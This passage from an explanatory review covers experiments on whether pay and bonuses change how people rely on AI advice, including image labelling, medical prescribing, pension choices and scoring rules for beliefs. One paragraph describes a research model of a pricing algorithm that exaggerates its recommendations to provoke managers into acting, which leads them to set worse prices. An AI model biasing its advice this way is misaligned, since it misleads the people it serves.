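If the test counts 60 people per group, the margin of error for a difference in accuracy is about plus or minus four percentage points. The targeted bonus could then plausibly have lowered accuracy by as much as three points or raised it by as much as five. Its most promising result, a gain of about seven points on images where people do better, isn't significant either, with a t statistic of about 1.4. The overall fall in acceptance is still significant, with t statistics above 7.

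Accuracy rose by 1.3 points on images with a targeted bonus and by 1.0 points on images without one. Holstein and colleagues also argue that the bonus worked by directing effort to the right images, because only the first gain was significant when each was tested separately. But the two gains are practically the same size.

The weights affect the averages too. For the acceptance rate, p is the share of suggestions a person accepts, and the formula gives much more weight to people who nearly always accept or nearly always refuse. Before the researchers' cap on extreme weights, someone who accepts one suggestion in 25 counts for more than six times as much as someone who accepts half. Many people in the bonus groups hardly ever accepted suggestions, so the weighting lowers those groups' averages. A plain average of the rates for the three kinds of image puts acceptance at 48% and 21% in the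 first two groups and 33% with the targeted bonus. Bonuses still reduced acceptance a lot, but by less than in the headline figures. The same method puts accuracy at 64% in the first two groups and 68% with the targeted bonus. A four-point gain would be worth having, but this one is just within the margin of error.

### Copying the AI to collect the bonus

On the images where the AI did better, the uniform-bonus group accepted its suggestions far less often than the standard group and got just as many answers right. If those participants had been rejecting good advice, their accuracy should have been lower.

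Many participants who chose to solve an image themselves still gave the AI's answer. The contract paid them the bonus if their label was right, even if the AI had just suggested it. Participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's label at a rate of 17.3% in the standard group, 45.4% with the uniform bonus and 31.8% with the targeted one. Some admitted doing this for the money. One wrote that even when the AI was correct, they would tend to solve the task themselves for the bonus.

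Holstein and colleagues call this gaming, but the rates overstate it because they also count people who reach the AI's answer on their own, such as someone who looks at a blurred dog and recognizes it. When a bonus leads more people to solve images on which the AI is right, these independent matches increase too. Researchers could separate copying from independent matches by showing some participants a wrong label and comparing how often they repeat it on the second screen with how often people who never saw a label give the same answer.

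If the matching rates are shares of all images, participants gave the AI's answer, by accepting it or entering a match, for about 65% of images in the standard group, 66% with the uniform bonus and 64% with the targeted one. These totals use acceptance rates averaged over the three kinds of image. With the headline acceptance rates, they would be 68%, 58% and 52%, so the size of any change is uncertain. Either way, deference fell much less than the use of the "accept" button, and perhaps hardly at all.

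An employer could prevent this kind of copying by hiding the AI's answer until the worker has committed to her own. But then she would have to work out every answer herself, so the AI would save her no effort. The employer would also need to find out which answers were right before paying anyone. Holstein and colleagues think this is most practical in work such as medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where organisations record individual decisions and can often observe the outcomes later.

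People offered the targeted bonus reported a higher mental workload than those on the standard contract. They also completed fewer images (23.6 compared with 25.4), although that difference could be due to chance. Multiplying images completed by headline accuracy gives about 15 correct labels per person with the targeted bonus and 16 with the standard contract, so a small gain in accuracy may not be worthwhile if the work takes longer.

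In this experiment, people who were paid 6p for each right answer and could see how confident the AI was accepted about half of its suggestions, and seldom accepted them on questions where people usually do better than the AI. All three groups had an accuracy incentive, so the experiment can't show the effect of switching from flat pay to accuracy pay.

### Medical students and extra prescriptions

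Doctors' pay can reward something other than a right answer. If a clinic earns more for each treatment, a doctor has a reason to prescribe an unnecessary one. In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) tested whether AI advice would reduce this overtreatment under three contracts. They recruited 120 students at a medical school in Wuhan and assigned 40 to each contract.

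The students answered 20 questions from the question bank for China's medical licensing exam. Each question described a patient and listed five medicines, only one of which was right. Students could choose one medicine or two, and the researchers counted any choice of two as overtreatment. After answering alone, each student saw a recommendation and a short explanation from ChatGPT 4.0 and answered again. The computer randomly chose whether to pay for the first or second set of answers. The students didn't learn which answers were right until the end.

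On flat pay, students earned 3 yuan a question whatever they chose. Under the second contract, they earned 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 for choosing two, right or wrong. The third contract rewarded accuracy and penalised overtreatment. It paid 6 yuan for the right medicine alone, 4.5 for the right one plus a wrong one, 1.5 for one wrong medicine and nothing for two. Under every contract, a good choice also increased a donation to a charity for children with leukaemia and cancer, so even students on flat pay had a reason to get the answer right if they cared about the charity.

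| | Flat pay | Pay per medicine | Accuracy pay with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chose two medicines** | | | |
| Alone | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| With AI | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| **Right medicine among those chosen** | | | |
| Alone | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| With AI | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| **Right medicine and no other** | | | |
| Alone | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| With AI | 64.3% | 45.3% | 69.1% |

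Among students who worked alone, those paid for accuracy included the right medicine about ten percentage points more often than those on flat pay, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for ability and other characteristics. With AI advice, the two pay groups were nearly identical, at 77.3% and 77.5%. The advice brought both groups to about the accuracy of ChatGPT, which was right 74% of the time across more than 800 questions.

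This is consistent with students in both groups mostly taking the AI's advice. When a student's first answer didn't include the medicine that ChatGPT recommended, the second answer included it about 91% of the time. Across the three groups, only 3.5% of final answers left out the recommended medicine. The rate was 4.7% with flat pay and 3.2% with accuracy pay, so there is no sign that accuracy pay made students more willing to contradict the AI.

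These figures also set an upper limit on how often students overrode the AI's errors. If ChatGPT was wrong on 26% of their questions, and students left out its recommendation only when it was wrong, they rejected its errors at most 18% of the time on flat pay and 12% with accuracy pay. The true rates were lower if they also rejected some good advice. Under the accuracy contract, choosing a right medicine instead of a wrong one was worth 4.5 yuan. That made students a little more accurate without AI, but it doesn't seem to have helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

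But following the AI was a reasonable policy, because ChatGPT was more accurate than the average student in every group and students got no feedback on when it was wrong. Checking its explanation would have required medical knowledge that many of them evidently lacked on these questions. In this respect, they were more like the people estimating apartment prices than those solving puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

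Paying per medicine changed how students used the advice much more. ChatGPT recommended a single medicine, and students almost always included it. But when a second medicine earned them 2 yuan more, they still chose two in 42.9% of their answers, compared with 9.8% under the contract with a penalty. The AI improved their knowledge, but they still had a reason to overprescribe. Their high accuracy also overstates how much the AI helped, because picking two medicines out of five gives a better chance of including the right one than picking one.

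Wang and colleagues estimate that money accounts for 57% of the overtreatment and other motives for 43%. They compared the overtreatment rate when students were paid per medicine with the rate of roughly 25% that remained when a second medicine earned nothing extra or cost money. The estimate is rough. Some of the remaining overtreatment was probably hedging by students who couldn't decide between two medicines, which would explain why the AI's advice reduced it.

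Students always answered alone first, so some of the improvement with AI could come from a second look at the question. A group that revised its answers without advice would show how much. Students also earned more under the accuracy contract, averaging 4.2 yuan a question alone and 4.9 with AI, compared with 3 yuan under flat pay. The contract's effects could therefore come partly from the amount of money instead of the way students earned it. The students were training as doctors, but they were answering examination questions, and no patient's health depended on their choices.

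### Effort at work

Outside the laboratory, the effort of acting on advice may matter as much as the reward for being right. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner studied detailed records of hotel-room prices that managers set with advice from an algorithm. Changing a price takes some effort, so a manager may leave it alone even when a different price would earn the hotel slightly more. The researchers treat this as a conflict of interest between the manager, who has to make the effort, and the algorithmic adviser.

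In their model, the algorithm biases its recommendations in response to this reluctance, which leads people to set worse prices. Suppose that a manager ignores any suggested change below €5. If the right change is a €4 increase, the algorithm could get a response only by recommending a larger one. The manager will then overcharge by following the recommendation exactly or undercharge by ignoring it.

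Garcia and colleagues did not randomise managers' pay, so their records can't show whether a bonus would improve prices. The acceptance rule suggests that a bonus would make small changes more worthwhile. In the earlier experiments, the AI gave the same advice whatever people earned. But if a workplace algorithm adapts to how people respond, a new contract could change its advice as well as people's willingness to follow it.

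## How studies pay and what that does to the results

Almost no two of the experiments described so far used the same payment rule, so their results are hard to compare. Payment rules vary at least as much in the wider literature. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, on decisions made with AI by participants from online platforms.

### What researchers pay and report

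| Payment described | Papers |
|---|---|
| Base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| Base pay only | 36 |
| Bonus only | 5 |
| No mention of pay | 8 |

(The review gives 41 papers with base pay only, but its total of 83 papers with base pay leaves room for just 36. One of the 97 papers is missing from the counts.)

Not all bonuses rewarded only accuracy. Some researchers paid them for completing an optional survey, and others made them depend partly on luck. At most 52 of the papers therefore describe an accuracy incentive, and 36 describe only base pay, so the objection about unmotivated participants applies to many of these studies. Research on AI advice draws on both economics and psychology, which have different customs on paying for performance, and studies are split between the two.

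Researchers who offered bonuses rarely explained how they chose the amount. One study paid $5 to anyone with accuracy above 65%. Another paid 50 cents for a close forecast and ten cents less for each additional five percentiles of error. In a third, researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone. People respond to the rule they believe applies, so this study in effect used a tournament. But participants who find out that everyone was paid have less reason to believe the next payment rule they read.

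Other researchers save money by paying for only one answer, chosen at random. In one study, a participant earned $1 if a randomly selected prediction was right. If she made 20 predictions, each correct one was worth five cents on average, so "a $1 bonus" could mean a dollar or a few cents per correct answer. To work out the stakes, readers need to know the amount, the number of questions and how many counted.

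Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how pay might have affected their results, and five discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide what the payment is for, set a fair base rate, design any bonus around that purpose, ask participants what they thought of the pay, and consider how it may have shaped the findings. They also offer a template for reporting these choices.

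Kaur and colleagues apply their advice to a trip-planning study that paid £0.20 for each right answer. Paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong would have discouraged participants from copying it, but the researchers decided against this because they wanted to measure how people rely on AI when nobody rewards them for relying on it well. The same concern applies to any bonus for disagreeing with an AI, which may improve decisions but keeps researchers from seeing how people would behave without the bonus.

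### What a rational participant would do

The payment rule also determines which answers count as mistakes. Suppose participants play doctors reading scans. An AI reports that a scan is healthy, and such reports are right 90% of the time. If the experiment pays ten cents for a right answer, a participant with no other information should agree, because agreeing earns nine cents on average and disagreeing earns one.

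Now suppose she takes the imaginary role seriously and thinks that missing a disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, agreeing with the AI does 0.1 × 20, or two units, on average, while disagreeing does 0.9. She should override the AI, although she will usually lose the ten cents. A researcher who scores only accuracy would call this underreliance. If the instructions mention patients and the bonus rewards accuracy, nobody can say which answer was rational.

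*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) points out that researchers also need to know the truth in every case they score. Guo and colleagues therefore ask researchers to specify what participants are judging, how the cases arise, what participants can see, which answers they can give, and what each answer earns. With these five elements, researchers can calculate what an ideal decision-maker would earn.

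In an example from Guo and colleagues, participants judge 20 cases alone and then again with an AI, and each right answer in the second round earns 50 cents. Suppose that one participant's first answers compare with the AI's as follows:

| | Cases | She is right | The AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| They disagree on an ordinary case | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| They disagree on an unusual case | 3 | 2 | 1 |

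The AI gets 14 cases right and she gets 12. If she must always trust one or the other, she should trust the AI and earn $7.00. If she can recognise the unusual cases, she should trust herself on those and the AI on the rest, and earn $7.50. The ideal decision-maker therefore follows the AI in three of the six disagreements.

A participant who follows the AI in five cases, including all the ordinary ones, earns $7.17 on average and loses 33 cents by relying on it too often. Another follows it in three cases, the ideal number, but chooses the unusual ones, so she earns only $5.50 and loses $2.00. A bonus that made people follow the AI less often would help the first participant a little and might not help the second at all.

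Guo and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier experiment on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, and the original researchers suspected that this overreliance was why explanations hadn't helped. But following the AI too often hurt participants' performance only a little, far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

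In another reanalysed experiment, about fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have earned more in nearly every condition by always following it. Such an experiment gives people little chance to show that they can improve on the AI.

The ideal is hard to calculate when every case is different, as with reviews or medical histories, because researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit for it by treating the outcomes in the data as predictable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases.

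Their ideal decision-maker also thinks without effort. The 33 cents in the example comes to less than two cents a case, so a participant who would give up four cents to avoid working on a case, as in the earlier examples, was right to forgo it. The calculation shows how much money people missed out on, but researchers need to know how much people would give up to avoid the work before they can say whether it was a mistake.

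### Paying people to say what they believe

Paying people can't correct a mistaken belief about an AI unless it leads them to learn something, so researchers need to measure beliefs as well as answers. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked 545 Americans to read transcripts of a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They earned $3 if their final answer was right on one transcript chosen at random from the five.

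The AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Participants who weren't told its accuracy expected it to get about three right, whichever group they were in. When the AI was right only once, these participants switched to its answer on 22% of the transcripts, compared with 14% for participants who were told its accuracy. Everyone had the same accuracy incentive, so the difference came from what they knew about the AI.

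Researchers can pay participants to report such beliefs honestly, but the obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a participant is 80% sure of an answer, and the researcher pays her one cent for each percentage point of stated confidence if she is right and one cent for each point of stated doubt if she is wrong. She earns 68 cents on average if she reports 80%, but 80 cents if she claims to be certain.

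A quadratic scoring rule removes this temptation by making the penalty grow with the square of the error. A participant who states a probability q of being right earns 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if she is right and 1 − q² dollars if she is wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues used almost exactly this formula to score participants' confidence in their own guesses. The last column of the table shows the average earnings of someone who is really 80% sure.

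| Stated confidence | Earned if right | Earned if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | 80 cents |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | 83 cents |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | 84 cents |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | 83 cents |
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | 75 cents |

The rule is incentive-compatible because participants earn the most on average by reporting their true beliefs, but the incentive is weak. Misreporting by ten percentage points costs them an average of one cent. The rule also assumes that participants care only about their average earnings. A cautious person may prefer to say 50%, which guarantees 75 cents.

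To avoid the second problem, economists developed a version in which the same formula sets the probability of winning a fixed prize instead of the size of the payment. A person who wants the best chance of the prize should then be honest, however she feels about risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do report the truth under this method. They told students the probability that a red urn had been chosen, such as eight in ten, and asked them to state it, with a prize of $8.

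The students had only to repeat a probability they had just read. When the screen showed how each report would affect their chances of winning, 41.5% of the reports were wrong. When it omitted these figures and said only that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, 21.7% were wrong. For probabilities other than 50%, the error rates were 52.8% with the figures and 20.3% without them. With the figures on screen, wrong reports also tended to be closer to 50% than the probability the students had read. One student explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

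A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the errors, but they remained more common than in the group without the figures. In another group, which began without figures and learned about the payoffs gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of measuring beliefs discourage truthful reports.

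This can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, men were more overconfident than women only when participants didn't see the figures. Suppose participants in an experiment on AI advice think the AI is right 80% of the time and they themselves are right 60% of the time. If every report moves a third of the way towards 50%, the answers become 70% and about 57%. The gap in trust shrinks from 20 points to 13, and a researcher would underestimate how much participants prefer the AI's judgment to their own.

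Paying participants for their stated beliefs can also distort their answers. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' experiment, a participant earned a fixed 75 cents for her first guess, right or wrong, and the quadratic rule set the payment for her stated confidence in it. Suppose she gives the three contestants chances of 60%, 35% and 5%. If she names the most likely contestant and honestly reports 60%, the rule pays 76 cents on average. If she names the *least* likely and honestly reports 5%, it pays 95 cents on average, because she is nearly certain to be wrong and says so. Few participants can have noticed this, and an extra dollar for each correct guess would have removed the incentive to name an unlikely contestant.

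Bhattacharya and colleagues used a simpler method to measure beliefs about the AI. Most participants estimated at the end how many of the AI's five guesses were right, without a specific reward. Smaller groups of 30 answered before seeing the guesses, and earned $1.50 if they named the exact number. This rule rewards people for naming the number they think most likely, which may differ from the average they expect. But the paid and unpaid answers were similar, at about three out of five.

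The timing and the payment changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out. The early question also significantly changed how often participants later switched to the AI's answers. So asking people how much they trust an AI may change the reliance that the researcher wants to explain.

### Looking up the answer

An accuracy incentive rewards a right answer from any source. Participants working at home can search the web or ask a chatbot, so a group assigned to work without AI may include people who used it.

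Suppose people working alone get half of the questions right and an outside chatbot gets 90% right. If a fifth of the group secretly asks the chatbot, the group's accuracy is 58%. If a bonus doubles that share, accuracy rises to 66%. The researcher would see an eight-point improvement, although nobody has reasoned any better. Among participants given a faulty AI, the same lookups would look like successful overrides of its advice. People on flat pay may also ask a chatbot, to save effort, so the bias could go in either direction.

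One defence is to choose questions whose answers are hard to find. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, reworded a logic question from the LSAT so that a search engine wouldn't return the answer. For an estimation task, they photographed their own jars, one with 403 chickpeas and another with 856 jellybeans. A participant can still paste the reworded question into a chatbot that reasons through it. They could also upload the photograph of a jar, though the chatbot could only estimate the count because many of the beans are hidden.

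The television transcripts were easier to trace because Bhattacharya and colleagues had downloaded the episodes from YouTube. But participants' first guesses were right only about 35% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so few people can have looked up the answers, at least at that stage.

Researchers can record when someone leaves the page, but this misses people who use a second device and also flags people who were reading an email. A short time limit makes outside help harder to use, but it also makes honest checking harder. A supervised laboratory gives researchers more control but a smaller sample. Researchers can check typed answers for pasted text, but they can't do this for multiple-choice answers.

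The errors of popular chatbots could provide another way to test whether paid participants asked them for answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants checked answers outside the study, but they found that two commercial models answered all the film questions correctly except the one about Monica's car. If paid participants improved by asking such models, they should not have improved on that question. If they did, they probably guessed better or distrusted the advice.

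Researchers could also allow outside help and record when participants use it. Employees who doubt an AI's answer are usually free to look for a better one, and a bonus that gets them to do so improves their work. But an experiment on whether money improves people's own judgment has to separate the answers they worked out themselves from those they found elsewhere.

### Cents in place of jobs and patients

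Many researchers pay bonuses to make an experiment more like real life. In Kaur and colleagues' review, 36 papers gave a purpose for their incentives, and for most it was realism. Some of the researchers doubted that the bonuses had achieved this, because people with a job to protect have other motives and face higher stakes. One group varied the amount at stake and found no effect on participants' trust in a model, but noted that it had tested only a limited range of amounts.

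Experiments with small stakes can still be informative, because the earlier formula for checking depends on the stakes multiplied by the chance of an error. If an experiment puts 20 cents at stake on each answer and the AI is wrong half the time, accepting an answer unchecked loses 10 cents on average. The average loss is the same in a job with $5 at stake on each answer and an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. If a check takes the same effort in both cases, the formula predicts the same behaviour.

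The two situations would still feel different, because she finds an error in every second check in the experiment but only one in every 50 checks on the job. Frequent errors remind her why she is checking, and when they are rare she may stop looking. An experiment with frequent errors may therefore exaggerate how well people stay alert at work, even if its stakes are tiny. Raising the bonus won't correct this. Making the errors rare and the session long would be more realistic, but it is expensive.

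The consequences also differ in kind. Under a piece rate, a participant loses the same amount for an error copied from the AI as for any other error, but a hospital might blame a doctor more, or less, for overriding a system than for following it. A doctor may also care about the patient whatever she earns, so an extra payment may change her decisions little, while participants who have no patient could respond much more to it. An experiment with very large bonuses, like the one that offered students in Nairobi a month's income, can test whether small stakes explain an error, but it can't reproduce years of training or the fear of harming someone.

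Researchers can make a task resemble a decision that participants really face. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited 400 South Korean employees who choose how to invest their own workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Their bonus depended on how the portfolio performed.

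About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. After seeing the advice, 81% of participants changed their portfolios, and those who did adopted about half of the suggested adjustment on average.

It is hard to say whether participants would follow the advice more or less with their own savings. They might study it more carefully, consult someone else, or do nothing. Choi and colleagues note that people tend to stay with the default in real retirement plans, whereas the next screen in the experiment invited everyone to reconsider. The task also shows a limit of accuracy incentives, because there is no single correct pension portfolio. A performance bonus gives participants a reason to care about returns, but it doesn't help them decide how much risk is right for their own retirement.

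### Deductions and a trial of penalties

Researchers sometimes deduct money for wrong answers to make the stakes feel higher. Kaur and colleagues cite prospect theory, which holds that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, but warn that heavy penalties could discourage people from taking part. A deduction from a bonus may also not feel like much of a loss, because a participant who has just read that she starts with $4.50 may not yet think of the money as hers.

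The effect of losses is easy to confuse with the effect of stakes. A rule that adds 25 cents for a right answer and deducts 25 cents for a wrong one has twice the stakes of a rule that only adds 25 cents, so people should try harder even if losses don't bother them. A fair test keeps the final payments identical, so that any difference in behaviour comes from how the payments are presented. For example, one group starts at zero and gains 50 cents for each right answer, while the other starts with 50 cents for every question and loses 50 cents for each wrong answer.

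*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered Clemson University trial, varies the penalty for wrong answers. The researchers, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky, planned to recruit 400 people on Prolific to count objects in pictures under a time limit. Participants complete 30 tasks with an AI available and 30 without, in random order. They start each set with $4.50 and gain 25 cents for each right answer. A wrong answer costs them 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on their group. The computer picks one of the two sets at random, and participants are paid for that set.

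The AI is right two-thirds of the time. Participants choose whether to reveal its answer and then whether to insert it with a button, so the researchers can distinguish looking at the advice from using it. After the first set with AI, participants spread tokens over possible levels of its accuracy, and a quadratic scoring rule determines their reward.

Before a third set of tasks, participants state the most they would pay for the AI. The computer then draws a price between $0.05 and $1.05, and anyone who offered at least that much gets the AI at the drawn price. Since their offers don't set the price, participants gain nothing by understating what the AI is worth to them.

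The researchers predict that people will offer more for the AI when the penalty is higher. This holds if participants must answer every question, but the registration includes a count of the tasks people attempt, which implies that they can skip some. This table assumes that a skipped question carries no penalty. Its last two columns describe a participant who is right half the time without the AI and knows how accurate the AI is.

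| Penalty | Average earnings from copying the AI | Extra earnings from the AI if she must answer | Extra earnings if she can skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents | 6.3 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 25 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents | 8.3 cents |
| 37.5 cents | 4.2 cents | 10.4 cents | 4.2 cents |

With the highest penalty, she would lose money by answering alone, so without an AI she should skip. The AI then no longer saves her from losses, so its value to her falls. If the trial finds that people don't offer more for the AI as the penalty rises, they may be acting sensibly. The range of prices could also hide how the AI's value changes with the penalty, because over 30 tasks the AI is worth at least $1.25 to her under every penalty, which is more than the highest possible price.

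Every group in the trial has an accuracy incentive, so the trial can't show the effect of switching from flat pay. A higher penalty also raises both the stakes and the minimum confidence at which a participant should answer. That minimum goes from 33% to 50% and then 60%.

The planned sample is large enough to detect an average effect of AI access on accuracy of 1.9 percentage points. Testing whether the penalty changes that effect is harder because it means comparing groups of about 133 people. If participants vary as much as the researchers assume, they could reliably detect a difference between two penalty groups only if it is at least about 4.7 points. The registration, last updated in September 2026, lists no results. Data collection was due to end on October 7.

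### A design that could separate the explanations

To find out whether pay stops people deferring to AI, researchers would need to vary the pay, the AI and the feedback separately. Half of the participants could work without an AI, and half could see an AI's answer beside each question. Within each half, a third would receive flat pay, a third ten cents for each right answer and a third a dollar for each right answer. Half of each of these six groups would learn after every question whether they had been right. Researchers could then separate the effect of the feedback from that of the bonus, which Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment did not do.

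Each person could answer 24 questions, with the AI right on 16 of them. The computer should randomly choose which eight the AI gets wrong for each participant, so that the questions with wrong advice are no harder than the rest. Some questions should have errors that anyone can find with a minute's work, such as by checking a sum, and others should need knowledge that most people lack.

Participants should answer only once. Bo and colleagues asked for an answer both before and after the advice, and paid a bonus for both, because they thought that online workers who see the advice immediately have little reason to engage with the task. That design suits research on engaged people, but here low engagement is part of what pay is supposed to change. A first answer also isn't needed to measure what people can do alone, because the groups without an AI show that.

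Researchers should measure beliefs with as little interference as possible. They could ask a random half of the AI users, before they start and again at the end, how many of the 24 answers they expect the AI to get right. Comparing this half with the other would show whether being asked changed how much they relied on the AI. If the researchers pay for these reports, the results of Danz and colleagues suggest that they should tell participants that honest reports pay best, without showing the payment figures on the screen. In that version of the urn experiment, participants could ask for the details afterwards, and only one of 60 did.

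If people defer mainly to save effort, offering a dollar for a correct answer should reduce the harm from wrong advice on questions they can check, even without feedback. If they overestimate the AI, feedback should lower their stated belief in its accuracy and make them defer less, perhaps even on flat pay. If they lack the skill to find the errors, neither the dollar nor the feedback should make them much more accurate on the harder questions, though feedback might make them more suspicious of the AI.

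The sample has to be large because the main question is about an interaction, namely whether pay reduces the harm that wrong advice does relative to working alone. Suppose individual accuracy on the relevant questions has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Researchers then need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. To detect a five-point change in the *difference* between people with and without AI, they need about 500 in each of four groups, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of all four.

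With three levels of pay, the study would need about 3,000 people. Varying the feedback as well wouldn't require more, as long as the researchers average over the feedback conditions. They would need about four times as many people to detect whether feedback changes pay's protective effect by five points.

If participants get 13 of the 24 questions right on average, a $1 bonus per correct answer would cost about $13,000 for 1,000 people, and a ten-cent bonus about $1,300, on top of the basic fees. The high-stakes group would also earn much more in total, and its members might work harder out of gratitude. Giving everyone else a larger fixed fee would remove this difference but would bring the cost to about $39,000.
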